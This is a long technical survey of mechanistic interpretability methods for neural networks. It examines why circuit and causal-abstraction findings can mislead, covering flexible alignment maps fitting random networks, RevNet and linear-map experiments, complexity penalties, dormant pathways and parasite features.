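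Competing circuits can also arise because a task is really several tasks. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, which differed in features such as the number of people in the prompt. Circuits found on one variant often failed on the other. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues excluded the edges of their three-edge circuit, they couldn't find an accurate circuit for the name task as a whole, but they could when they treated its two word orders as separate tasks.

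The circuit a researcher finds also depends on the size of the parts used to describe it. In five models from three families, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components were consistent across examples of a task but largely the same for unrelated tasks, while circuits made of individual neurons were specific to the task but varied from example to example. A researcher can therefore make a circuit look more stable by describing it more coarsely, but the description will be less specific to the task.

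### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating explanations as statistical estimates. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. Because their analysis didn't correct for the large number of brain regions tested, it found some that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs.

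Once a researcher has specified the questions, the permitted explanations and a measure of error D, the risk of an explanation e is its average error over the questions q:

L(e) = average over q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q).

An interpretability method uses a limited number of runs to estimate which explanation has the lowest risk. That explanation is identifiable if every other explanation with equally low risk differs from it only in ways the researcher has agreed to ignore. For a circuit, the usual question is what the network outputs when everything outside the circuit is removed. When the questions are about activation swaps and each wrong prediction counts as one error, interchange-intervention accuracy is one minus the risk.

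*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses this framework to separate four problems that researchers often group as fragility. The estimate may vary with the sample, even the best explanation may fit poorly, several explanations may fit equally well, or the measured quantity may not be the one the claim is about. Only the third is non-identifiability. Among the studies above, the ten-edge circuits that perform no better than guessing illustrate poor fit. Yavuz's capital-city neurons illustrate a mismatched claim, because a large effect from zeroing them would not show that they store the answer. Sampling variation seems to contribute little to Mahale's result, because fixing the seed hardly changed the flip rate.

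Comparing the trained network with randomised ones addresses another part of the problem. A researcher applies the same method to, say, 100 copies of the network with random weights and counts how many score at least as high as the trained network. The p-value is that count plus one, divided by 101. In one test, linear probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, beat chance at predicting whether a film review was positive, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the randomised copies. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The same logic applied to the untrained models that matched trained ones in the comparison with fine-tuning.

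Using randomised weights as a control tests whether training produced the result, while Yavuz's control of swapping between questions tests whether the neurons carry information about a particular question. Neither control shows that an explanation is the only one, because two rival circuits could both do far better than any randomised network.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) points out that a circuit depends on the analysis procedure as well as the model, yet researchers seldom report how much it varies. Repeating the search with new prompts and other reasonable settings would measure that variation. Mahale applies this idea in a proposed rule that would let a provider file a statement only if a large majority of defensible analyses support it. Even the loosest version tested requires 80% support, and the most common statement reached about half that.

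### Stating the assumptions

A causal claim about a circuit also depends on assumptions that the circuit's accuracy score doesn't test. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists three for activation patching: the circuit includes all the causal pathways, patching doesn't activate a dormant parallel pathway, and the chosen metric captures the behaviour of interest. Redundancy in the model could make the first two false.

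Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers, including well-known work on circuits, sparse autoencoders and causal abstraction. None had a section stating its identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part, and none included a test designed to falsify a core assumption. Five treated a score such as faithfulness (how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour) as support for a causal claim without saying what else the claim required. Only two clearly separated the score from the claim's other requirements, and both were mainly critiques of existing methods.

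The audit is too small to show how common the problem is. Even if the ten papers had been a random sample, finding no such section in any of them would be compatible with up to about a quarter of all papers having one. But Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and a single person coded them. A missing heading is also less serious than a missing assumption, as the six partial discussions show.

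An extension to 30 papers with two coders again found no dedicated section, but it adds little because the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which wouldn't show a section in the main text. The coders also often disagreed on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26.

The case for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts. Lin and Liu borrow the norm of disclosure from econometrics, where researchers who claim a causal effect state the conditions under which their data would support it. They ask authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. They acknowledge that these disclosures could become boilerplate. Stating assumptions helps readers choose the next experiment,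 though it doesn't make an explanation identifiable. For example, an author who stated the assumption that no parallel pathway exists would have a reason to remove the circuit and search again, as *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* did.

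## Random networks that fit a chosen algorithm perfectly

The definition of causal abstraction does not limit how complicated the alignment map may be, so every study that uses it depends on an assumption about the map. Sutter and colleagues prove that without a limit on the map's complexity, and under fairly mild conditions, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task. They also trained flexible maps on networks with random weights, and with these maps some of the networks responded to swaps almost exactly as a chosen algorithm would. A high interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is therefore evidence about a network only if the researcher has restricted the map.

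### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem covers interchange interventions, which insert only values that the network itself produces when it runs. It has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Texts of finite length and digital images meet this condition, but vectors of arbitrary real numbers don't.
2. In every layer, no two inputs have the same hidden state.
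3. Every output is reachable from every layer. That is, for each output, some hidden state makes it the single most probable one.
4. The algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers. Each variable gets a coordinate of its own, in a later layer than the variables it depends on, and every layer has at least one coordinate to spare.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, the assumption that inputs never share a hidden state holds with probability 1 for a transformer with random initial weights, even though layers can discard information. Two inputs can share a state only if some weight has one exact value, and a weight drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of taking that value. There are countably many pairs of inputs, so the probability that any pair collides is also zero. In this proof, the hidden state is that of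 a whole layer, across all positions in the text.

No such proof covers simpler networks, whose layers can map many inputs to zero. For the small network in their main experiment, Sutter and colleagues instead compared the hidden states of 1.28 million random inputs. They repeated this ten times and never found two inputs with the same hidden state.

### The proof idea in a network with four inputs

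Suppose a network computes XOR of two inputs, A and B, and one of its layers has two neurons. The first neuron already holds the answer, and later layers output 1 if it is above 0.5. The second neuron holds a number from 1 to 4 that identifies the combination of A and B, and later layers ignore it.

| Input (A, B) | Hidden state | State after the alignment map |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
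| (0, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 2) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 3) | (3, 3) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 4) | (4, 4) |

The candidate algorithm stores A and then outputs 1 if the stored value differs from B. We can choose an alignment map that gives this algorithm an IIA of 100%, even though it seems a poor description of this layer, where the network has already finished the comparison.

The last column of the table shows what the map does to the four ordinary states. The first new coordinate stands for the stored value of A, which is 1 if the coordinate is 3 or 4. The second is the spare coordinate.

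An interchange intervention edits the run on one input, the base, using a value from another input, the source. If the base is (0, 0) and the source is (1, 0), swapping the first coordinate gives the pair (3, 1). This pair identifies both inputs, so it determines the algorithm's output after the swap. The stored value is 1 and B is 0, so the output should be 1. No input produces (3, 1) without a swap, so we can choose the hidden state that the inverse map assigns to it. If we choose (1, 5), the network outputs 1.

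There are 16 pairs of base and source. In four, the base and source are the same, so the swap changes nothing and the network gives its usual correct answer. In the other twelve, the algorithm outputs 1 six times and 0 six times. We assign the six pairs with output 1 to the unused states (1, 5) to (1, 10) and the six with output 0 to (0, 5) to (0, 10), and the network then agrees with the algorithm on all 16. If we allow only rotations, at most 11 of the 16 can agree.

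The only constraint on these assignments is that the network must have enough unused states for each output. We could assign the twelve pairs in any of 2¹² = 4,096 patterns, so the same network would fit a different one-variable algorithm for XOR just as well.

The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. It gives each ordinary hidden state its own value on every coordinate, so that any one coordinate identifies the whole state. This is possible because there are only countably many such states and uncountably many real numbers. The spare coordinate records the earlier steps. A small change to a hidden state doesn't alter which output is most probable, so each output has uncountably many hidden states. Since there are only countably many swapped combinations, there are always enough unused states for them.

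In this construction, the coordinate that supposedly stores A identifies the entire input, and the inverse map, rather than the network, computes what the algorithm would do with that input.

### How researchers train the map

In practice, researchers learn the map from data with distributed alignment search, a method that Geiger and colleagues introduced. They first decide how many coordinates will stand for each variable of the algorithm, and then repeat three steps:

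1. Draw a base and one or more sources, and use the algorithm to calculate the correct output after the swap.
2. Make the same swap in the network, using the current map, and record how much probability the network gives to that output.
3. Adjust the map by gradient descent to raise this probability, while leaving the network's own weights unchanged.

Researchers then measure the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on new swaps. The search uses only the final outputs, so it doesn't check whether a coordinate stores its variable. The algorithm also supplies the correct outputs, so a sufficiently flexible map can learn to do the algorithm's computation itself.

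Sutter and colleagues compared three types of map. The identity map leaves the hidden state unchanged, so only groups of neurons can stand for variables, and a search picks these neurons one at a time. The orthogonal linear map, used in the original method, is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

The third type is a reversible network, or RevNet, which splits the state into two halves, u and v. Each layer replaces u with u + F(v) and then v with v + G(u), where F and G are small neural networks. Subtracting the same terms in reverse order recovers the original state, so the map is invertible however complicated F and G are. Adding layers makes the map more flexible. In the main experiment, the RevNet had ten layers, while the network it was meant to explain had three.

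### Trained and untrained networks on the equality task

That experiment used the task from Geiger and colleagues in which the correct output is (w = x) = (y = z). Each item was a vector of four random numbers, and the network had 16 neurons per layer. In the original study, the best rotation for the algorithm that makes both comparisons reached an IIA of 100% in the first layer, 57% in the second and 50% in the third. These scores might suggest that the network stores the two comparisons in its first layer but not in its third.

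When Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment, linear maps again did much worse in the third layer, but RevNets achieved nearly perfect IIA in all three layers. The apparent location of the comparisons therefore depends on the type of map. This makes sense if the third layer still has a different state for every input, because a RevNet can then recompute the comparisons from that state, even if the network no longer uses them.

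In the best of five runs, the most flexible maps also reached an IIA of over 80% on the first layer of an untrained network. Guessing would give about 50%, and an untrained network does no better than guessing on the task, so the map must have supplied much of the missing computation.

Geiger and colleagues had run a similar control with rotations. The search could not raise the IIA at all in small random networks, and succeeded only when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They took this as evidence that the method cannot construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. This holds for rotations in small networks, but the later experiment shows that it doesn't extend to RevNets.

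As training went on, simpler maps achieved higher IIA. The complexity of the map needed to reach a given IIA therefore carries some information about what the network has learned, even where the IIA of the most flexible map does not.

### Networks trained to use a known algorithm

The clearest test of whether IIA can identify an algorithm uses networks whose algorithm the experimenters chose. The task involves three comparisons, p, q and r, each checking whether two vectors are equal. The correct output is (p and q) or (q and r), which is the same as q and (p or r). One algorithm stores the values of "p and q" and "q and r", and the other stores the values of q and "p or r".

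Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use each algorithm. During training, they swapped values between runs and required the network to give the output that its assigned algorithm would give after the swap. They then froze both networks and tested both algorithms on each:

| Algorithm the network was trained to use | Linear maps: that algorithm | Linear maps: the other algorithm | RevNets: both algorithms |
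|---|---|---|---|
| Stores "p and q" and "q and r" | Apparently perfect | About 75% | Almost no difference |
| Stores q and "p or r" | Apparently perfect | About 65% | Perfect for both |

The linear scores are for the second layer, where training had placed the variables. These scores identified the right algorithm in both networks, while the RevNet scores did not distinguish between the algorithms. This is strong evidence against relying on the IIA of a RevNet. It is weaker evidence in favour of linear maps, because training had put each variable in its own group of neurons, the easiest case for a linear map.

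In a network trained normally on the task, the two types of map favoured different algorithms. Linear maps gave a higher IIA to the algorithm that stores q and "p or r". Single-layer RevNets, even very small ones, gave a nearly perfect score to the algorithm that stores "p and q" and "q and r", but in the second layer they never gave a perfect score to the other algorithm. Sutter and colleagues hypothesise that the network may first have stored the variables linearly and later moved to a non-linear code.

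### Untrained language models

Sutter and colleagues also tested the name task, indirect object identification, on Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The candidate algorithm stores one variable, whether the giver is the person named first or second, and outputs the other person's name. In the earlier sentence about Mary and John, John is the giver, so the algorithm outputs "Mary". If we replace the stored value with the one from a sentence where the person named first is the giver, it outputs "John".

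Each map was trained on a million swaps, made in the model's middle layer using half of the coordinates. Only the two larger models learn this task in training, but with RevNets the algorithm reached 100% IIA on the untrained versions of all four.

With a flexible map, the fully trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models had lower IIA than their randomly initialized versions, possibly because the hidden states of small models become concentrated in a few directions late in training. This would make it harder for the map to extract the necessary information.

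For the 410-million-parameter model, they repeated the analysis at several stages of training. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. The results depended on the map:

| Map | IIA over the course of training |
|---|---|
| RevNet with 8 layers | Nearly perfect at every stage, including before training |
| RevNet with 4 layers | Mostly high, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| RevNets with 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
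| Linear | Rose roughly with the model's accuracy, and came close to perfect only at the end |

The linear map's score thus tracked the model's skill much better than the eight-layer RevNet's did. But even the linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so the map may have learned part of the task itself. Because of this pattern, Sutter and colleagues lean towards the view that the model stores this variable linearly, but they say they have no formal argument for it.

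These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that solves the task. The four-input example shows why a network that can't solve it can still score well. The construction relies on the network's own answers only when the swap leaves the state unchanged, as it does when the base and source are the same. This happens in a quarter of all combinations with four inputs, but in only one in a thousand with 1,000 inputs. For the other combinations, each output only has to be reachable from some hidden state, because the map can be chosen so that the swap produces that state.

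### Existence and learnability

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that a researcher can find it from a limited number of swaps, or that a map trained on some inputs will work on others. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. Two of their experiments show how large the gap can be between a map existing and being learnable.

In the equality task, one algorithm stores only the first item and leaves all the comparisons for the last step. Its IIA stayed at about 50% with every type of map, including the ten-layer RevNet. Even on the 1.28 million swaps used to train it, the RevNet's IIA was no higher than 55%. When Sutter and colleagues trained it on only 1,000 swaps, it reached over 99% on those same swaps. They conclude that the hidden states contain the first item, but the RevNet has too little capacity to extract it for so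 many inputs.

Measurements of the hidden states support this explanation. The closest two random inputs with the same comparison results were about 0.085 apart. In the network's third layer, the closest two hidden states with the same comparison results were only 0.0003 apart, while the closest two with different results were 0.015 apart. Training had almost merged the states that this algorithm needs to keep separate, so the low score reflects a property of the network as well as the limits of the map. During the first half of training, the same algorithm had reached a somewhat higher IIA in the third layer, but the IIA then declined.

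The other experiment changed the names in the language task. In the main version, the test sentences were new, but their names could also appear in the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested only on names that weren't in the training sentences, they could no longer find a successful map for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the RevNet still had perfect IIA on the new names, and the linear map had reasonably high IIA.

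The map for the untrained model had probably learned something about each name separately, since random weights give it no general rule to use. Testing on new names therefore exposes a map that works only on a random network. But this test may not distinguish between rival algorithms in a trained network. In the networks with a known algorithm, the test inputs were newly drawn random vectors, and RevNets still fitted both algorithms.

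A failed search is also hard to interpret. Among five versions of the 410-million-parameter model trained from different random seeds, one learned the task, but even complex maps did not fit it. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to poor training of the map, since they had not tuned its settings extensively. On the untrained 31-million-parameter model, the map's training loss stayed flat between steps 4,000 and 6,000, then fell suddenly. A researcher who stopped at step 6,000 might have concluded that the algorithm did not fit.

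### The non-linear representation dilemma

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If researchers allow only linear maps, they assume that the network stores its variables linearly and will miss any it stores another way. If they allow non-linear maps, IIA tends to rise with the map's complexity, and no principle determines how much complexity is acceptable.

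A network may store a variable non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes small recurrent networks that store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the sequence in the vector's magnitude. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained language model stores non-linearly, so for language models the drawback of using only linear maps is so far mostly hypothetical.

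An older dispute about probes raised the same problem. A more powerful probe recovers more information from a hidden state, but it may compute that information itself. Researchers proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise, or reporting its accuracy together with its complexity, but never agreed on the right balance.

A linear map doesn't guarantee a meaningful result either. In the four-input network, suppose the algorithm stores "A and B", and outputs 1 if A or B is true and the stored value is false. We can rotate the coordinates so that one of them measures the first neuron minus twice the second, and swap only that coordinate. All 16 results then agree with the algorithm. This works because the rotation lets the second neuron, which later layers ignore, affect the first, which they read. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found similar effects in pretrained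 language models, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. One of these maps made a model appear to use the gender of a sentence's subject to choose between a singular and a plural verb.

### Regression solvers

The theorem does not apply directly to transformers trained on regression, because their inputs and outputs are real numbers, so the inputs are not countable. It is also harder to rule out that two prompts share a hidden state. A prompt with 40 examples of 20 features contains over 800 numbers, and no continuous function can give every such prompt its own state if the state has only 64 numbers. The state of a whole layer, across all positions, is large enough to give each prompt its own.

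These differences matter less in an experiment, because it uses a finite number of prompts and the construction for four inputs works for any finite number, as long as their hidden states differ. The equality task also had continuous inputs, and RevNets still reached over 80% on an untrained network.

The outputs require a larger change to the argument. In classification, a region of hidden states leads to the same most probable answer, but a regression network outputs a number, which almost any small change to the hidden state will alter. If the researcher counts predictions within some tolerance as correct, a region of states is again suitable. Even without a tolerance, a linear readout uᵀh + v gives the same prediction for every state on a plane perpendicular to u. The reachability assumption can still fail, because networks with GPT-2's design can't output numbers above a fixed limit.

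For a finite set of prompts with predictions inside that limit, a sufficiently flexible map could therefore make a transformer appear to store Newton iteration's matrix M, whatever it really computes, and another map could make it appear to store gradient descent's weight vector. A high IIA with such a map would not be evidence for either solver over the other, and a low IIA might only mean that the search for a map had failed, as it did for the algorithm that stores the first item. Sutter and colleagues did not test regression, so it is unknown how easily a RevNet would learn these maps.

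This problem also affects the test in which the experimenter replaces the answers halfway through the computation, after which Newton iteration and gradient descent give different results. If the experimenter locates the stored answers with a flexible map trained to produce one solver's result, getting that result is little evidence that the network uses that solver. The experimenter has to locate the answers without using either solver's prediction. This is possible in the linear-attention networks, where a known entry of the hidden state holds each answer at first and its residual after the first layer.

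## Restrictions proposed to keep causal abstraction informative

Researchers use causal abstraction partly to avoid what *Causal Abstraction* calls "just-so" stories, explanations that have nothing to do with a network's internal workings. Such stories can pass the test if the alignment map is unrestricted, so Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers need an assumption about how networks encode information. Researchers could assume that the encoding is linear, penalize complicated maps, require explanations to hold on new inputs, or require interventions to use the network's normal pathways. Each of these rules excludes some bad explanations but not all of them.

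### Linear maps

Most studies allow only linear maps, usually rotations. They rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network encodes each concept along a direction or in a subspace of its hidden state. One reason to expect this is that a transformer's components first multiply the hidden state by a matrix, so they can read a linearly encoded variable in one step. The restriction also helped in tests on networks trained to use a known algorithm, where linear maps identified the right algorithm and RevNets did not.

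In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues list studies that found linear encodings for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, grammar and other tasks. They add that all these studies assumed any relevant structure would be linear. A linear search can't find anything else, so finding linear encodings this way doesn't show that they are the rule. If the search finds nothing, the network may not use the variable, or may encode it nonlinearly.

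Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. The method taught in schools requires carrying a one when the units add up to more than 9, but a search using rotations finds no variable for the carry in the model. Either the model doesn't carry, or it stores the carry in a way that rotations can't isolate.

Whether an encoding is linear can also depend on how the researcher defines the variable. Researchers who trained a transformer on moves from Othello games first reported that it encoded the board non-linearly. Later work found a linear encoding by defining the variable as whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white. A disc's colour depends on both whether it belongs to that player and whether that player is black, and no linear function of these two facts gives the colour.

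### A charge for complexity

Researchers could penalize non-linear maps for their complexity instead of banning them. They have tried this with probes and proposed two ways to set the penalty.

One proposed restriction was the control task, in which the researcher gives every word an arbitrary label, so that "cat" is always 7 and "run" is always 3, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The probe can only succeed by memorising them. The researcher subtracts the probe's accuracy on the control task from its accuracy on the real task. If a flexible probe scores 97% on the real task and 90% on the control task, and a linear probe scores 95% and 60%, the linear probe scores higher overall, by 35 points to 7. But the subtraction penalises each point of memorisation as much as it rewards each point of accuracy on the real task, and there is no particular reason to weight them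 equally.

The other proposal, description length, does have a natural unit. It is the number of bits needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the hidden states, including the bits that describe the probe. Suppose a flexible probe takes 200 bits to describe and is 99% accurate, while a linear one takes 20 bits and is 95% accurate. Correcting mistakes then takes about 0.08 bits per label for the flexible probe and 0.29 for the linear one.

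| Labels to send | Flexible probe, total bits | Linear probe, total bits |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 240 | 163 |
| 1,000 | 281 | 306 |

The linear probe ranks first with 500 labels but not with 1,000, although the probes and the network are the same. The result also depends on the code used to describe the probe. These choices are reasonable for measuring how easily one can extract information, but they don't determine how much complexity is too much. Neither method tests whether the network uses the information.

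Alignment maps raise the same difficulty. One control is to fit the same type of map to an untrained network and subtract the resulting IIA from the trained network's. This would rule out the eight-layer RevNet on the name task, where it scored almost perfectly before training. But the control only tests whether training made a difference, so two rival algorithms could both pass. The choice between them could then depend on how heavily complex maps are penalised. In the normally trained network for the task with three comparisons, one algorithm scored higher with linear maps and the other with single-layer RevNets, so a heavy penalty would favour the first and a light penalty the second.

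### The triviality argument and generalisation

The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) raised a similar problem, arguing that on a loose definition of "implements", physical systems implement computations far too easily. Suppose a rock passes through four distinct physical states in sequence, and a machine alternates between states A and B. If we call the rock's first and third states "A" and its second and fourth "B", the rock implements the machine under that definition.

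David Chalmers replied with a stricter definition. The machine's state must divide into components, each with its own part of the physical system, and the causal relations between the parts must match the machine's rules, even for states that never occurred. The rock doesn't meet this definition because its labels describe only one sequence of events. Causal abstraction makes Chalmers's requirements precise, but Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that an unrestricted map can still meet them. Geiger and colleagues therefore describe the theorem as a stronger version of the triviality argument.

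They accept its conclusion. If a suitable map exists, an experimenter can in principle control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts and change one variable without changing the others. They are inclined to call this implementation, however strange the map, but they deny that every true claim of implementation is a good explanation.

They illustrate this with a circuit for the equality task, whose correct output is (w = x) = (y = z). One of its two internal variables stores whether w equals x. The other stores the final answer, computed directly from all four items, so no variable stores whether y equals z. Yet we can recover that comparison, because y equals z exactly when the two stored values agree. After this change of variables, the circuit implements the algorithm that makes both comparisons.

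The interventions are awkward, however. To set the first comparison to "equal" without affecting the second, an experimenter has to fix the first variable at true and rewrite the rule for the other variable so that it only compares y with z. Geiger and colleagues count this as implementation, but they would hesitate to explain a child's success on the task this way if the child used such a circuit.

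For them, a good explanation helps predict what a system will do with new inputs or after further training. If a child really uses the two-comparison algorithm to compare shapes and faces, the child should also succeed with arrows, once able to tell up from down. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which locating a model's variables with linear maps helped predict its behaviour on variants of a task. In one type of variant, a question about whether a price lies between two numbers might use Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

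Testing generalisation solves part of the problem, because a map that merely memorises should fail on new inputs, as the maps for the untrained language model did on unfamiliar names. Geiger and colleagues also point out that Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty finding the required maps, even with RevNets, although several algorithms were easy to fit. But maps for rival algorithms can generalise equally well, as they did with RevNets in the networks with a known algorithm.

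A misleading explanation can pass intervention tests even when the map between the network and the algorithm is simple. Suppose a network has two inputs that are always equal in the data. It copies the first input to a hidden unit and then to the output, and the second input has no effect on the output. The candidate algorithm has one input, a middle variable and an output, each a copy of the one before. Its input stands for the network's second input, and its middle variable stands for the hidden unit. The algorithm correctly predicts the result of every intervention on the middle variable. For example, if both inputs are 0 and we set the hidden unit to 1, the network and the algorithm both output 1. But the algorithm treats the wrong input as the cause, so it fails on the input (1, 0), where it predicts 0 and the network outputs 1.

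One could reply that every causal model assumes some range of inputs. For any finite set of inputs, we can construct a second network that behaves identically on that set but differently elsewhere, so no explanation is guaranteed to hold on all new inputs. One could also restrict the explanation to cases where the two inputs are equal. Its predictions would then be correct, but it would still assign a causal role to an input that has none. The failure on (1, 0) reveals an error that was already present when the inputs were equal, so generalisation is better seen as a way to detect a wrong mechanism than as a definition of the right one.

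### Dormant pathways

Another kind of restriction concerns the pathway through which an intervention works. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that swapping activations can have the expected effect by opening a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

The simplest example is a network that outputs its input x. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning it is always 0 on real inputs but would affect the output if it changed. The third carries x to the output.

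Suppose we run the network on 1 and copy in values from a run on 5. Copying the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. We can instead copy the component along the direction that combines the first and second units equally. This splits the first unit's difference between the runs equally across the two units, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is again 5, although the third unit still holds 1, because the copy transfers information from the disconnected first unit to the normally dormant second unit, which affects the output.

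Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using the name task. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction in a feed-forward block that seemed to store which name came first. This block compresses 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions are disconnected, meaning they can't affect its output. They removed the disconnected part of the direction and repeated the swap. For comparison, they did the same with a direction in the main hidden state after that layer, where the disconnected part was whatever the three main name-copying heads could not read.

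| Location of the direction | Preference for the correct name removed by the swap | After removing the disconnected part | Swaps that flipped the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block | 46.7% | 13.5% | 4.2% |
| Main hidden state | 140.7% | 127.5% | 74.8% |

A value above 100% means that, on average, the model came to score the wrong name higher than the correct one. The direction in the main hidden state passes the test, but the one in the feed-forward block loses most of its effect. Swapping the block's entire activation slightly raises the correct name's score relative to the wrong one's. Makelov and colleagues call a direction like the one in the feed-forward block an interpretability illusion.

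Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test also rejects good explanations. In the three-unit network, they applied the test to the third unit, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Part of that unit's direction is disconnected too, because raising the third unit by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. After they removed this part, the swap raised the output only from 1 to 1.8, 20% of the original effect.

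This objection depends on Wu and colleagues having left the remaining part of the direction at its shortened length. A swap along a direction normally requires rescaling it to length 1, which returns the output to 5. Rescaling does the same for the suspicious direction. Without rescaling, the suspicious direction retains 40% of its effect, more than the correct one does. Neither version of the test identifies the correct direction in this network, because the network has only one output and so only one direction that matters. The feed-forward block has 768 outputs, so the example doesn't show that the test fails there.

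Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. They consider an IIA of 4.2% weak evidence that the block stores the name's position, since the model answers about 92% of the prompts correctly. The measure of preference can also mislead. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, about half the preference disappears, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure because several components usually contribute to an answer, so three with an effect of this size could together change it.

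In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues made GPT-2 XL give the wrong city for a landmark, again through a disconnected direction. Wu and colleagues rightly point out that each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it may only insert one memorised answer. Makelov and colleagues have stronger evidence from the name task, where they tested on new names and sentence templates. They also found a direction with an even larger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones, so such an effect can't reveal something that the block learned.

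The two groups partly agree about the "illusion" in the three-unit network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the directions' roles are artificial, because rotating the coordinates swaps the suspicious direction and the natural one. Wu and colleagues describe the network as computing x − x + x, which copies the input in two ways, and conclude that both explanations are correct abstractions. They state that causal abstraction cannot determine whether two systems have the same structure, only whether a given set of interventions distinguishes them.

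One could instead require every swap to leave the network in a state it reaches naturally. This would block the construction behind the theorem. In the earlier network with four inputs, all twelve swaps between different inputs ended in states that no input produces. But the rule would also exclude much existing work. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) measured the distance between natural and altered hidden states for three common methods, including distributed alignment search. All three moved the states further from the natural ones than samples of natural states were from each other, even when the model's behaviour matched the prediction. Some of these differences are harmless because later layers ignore them, so a strict rule would reject good explanations as well as bad ones.

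### Parasite features

A pathway can mislead even when it is active. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues describe a false variable that combines two directions, both of which a network may use normally. One direction separates the inputs by some property, and the other changes the output. They start with an imaginary language model that has an extra neuron recording whether a sentence's subject is masculine or feminine. The rest of the model doesn't use this neuron, but a map that combines it with the direction for singular and plural verbs makes gender appear to control the verb.

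The mechanism depends on how a linear map performs a swap. If only one coordinate changes, the new state is

h + ⟨r, h′ − h⟩ v,

where h is the base state and h′ the source state. The swap reads the difference between the two along direction r and writes it along direction v. For a rotation, r and v are the same direction. Other linear maps can read along one direction and write along another, and can amplify what they write.

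Suppose the first coordinate of the state is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one. The second coordinate is −1 for every sentence, and the model produces a plural verb if this coordinate rises above 0. With r = (1, 0) and v = (1, 2), swapping a feminine source into a masculine base changes (−1, −1) to (1, 3), so the verb becomes plural. A rotation can raise the second coordinate by at most 1, to 0, which is not enough to make the verb plural. If the genders were twice as far apart, a rotation could raise it by 2, which would be enough.

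*Parasite Features* proves general versions of both results. Linear maps can find a parasite if the property separates the inputs cleanly enough relative to the variation within each group. Rotations can too, but under stricter conditions, because they can't amplify.

The experiments used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the whole hidden state, applies a linear map to two of the resulting coordinates, and swaps one of them. In the gender task, Sutter and colleagues trained the map on 400 sentence pairs and tested it on 50 more. It worked in Pythia-1B, and in Qwen2-1.5B it raised the odds of the target verb form about 17-fold in the best layer, compared with about 8-fold for a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both maps raised them about 12-fold. Rotations alone can therefore produce sizeable effects for a rule that English doesn't have.

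Nobody would propose that rule as an explanation, but the carry in addition is a serious candidate, and a published benchmark includes it. If the carry from 18 + 11, which is zero, replaces the carry in 27 + 64, the answer should change from 91 to 81. Rotations can't produce this effect reliably in Llama 3.1 8B, but the slightly more flexible map can. Three further results suggest that what it found is a parasite:

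- **Other amounts.** The researchers trained the same type of map to change the answer by 1, 2, or any other number up to 9, instead of 10. It succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every number, though no method of addition carries a 7.
- **Removal.** Deleting the two coordinates that the map had found reduced the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random coordinates left it at 99.1%.
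- **Geometry.** The carry separated the inputs along one direction, while the answer changed along a perpendicular one. For ordinary agreement between a subject and its verb, the singular and plural inputs already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

The results for other amounts are the most persuasive, because they show that the map fits nine algorithms the model can't be using. The removal test is weaker, since other parts of a model sometimes compensate for a deleted one. The model may still carry, because it could store the carry non-linearly somewhere else.

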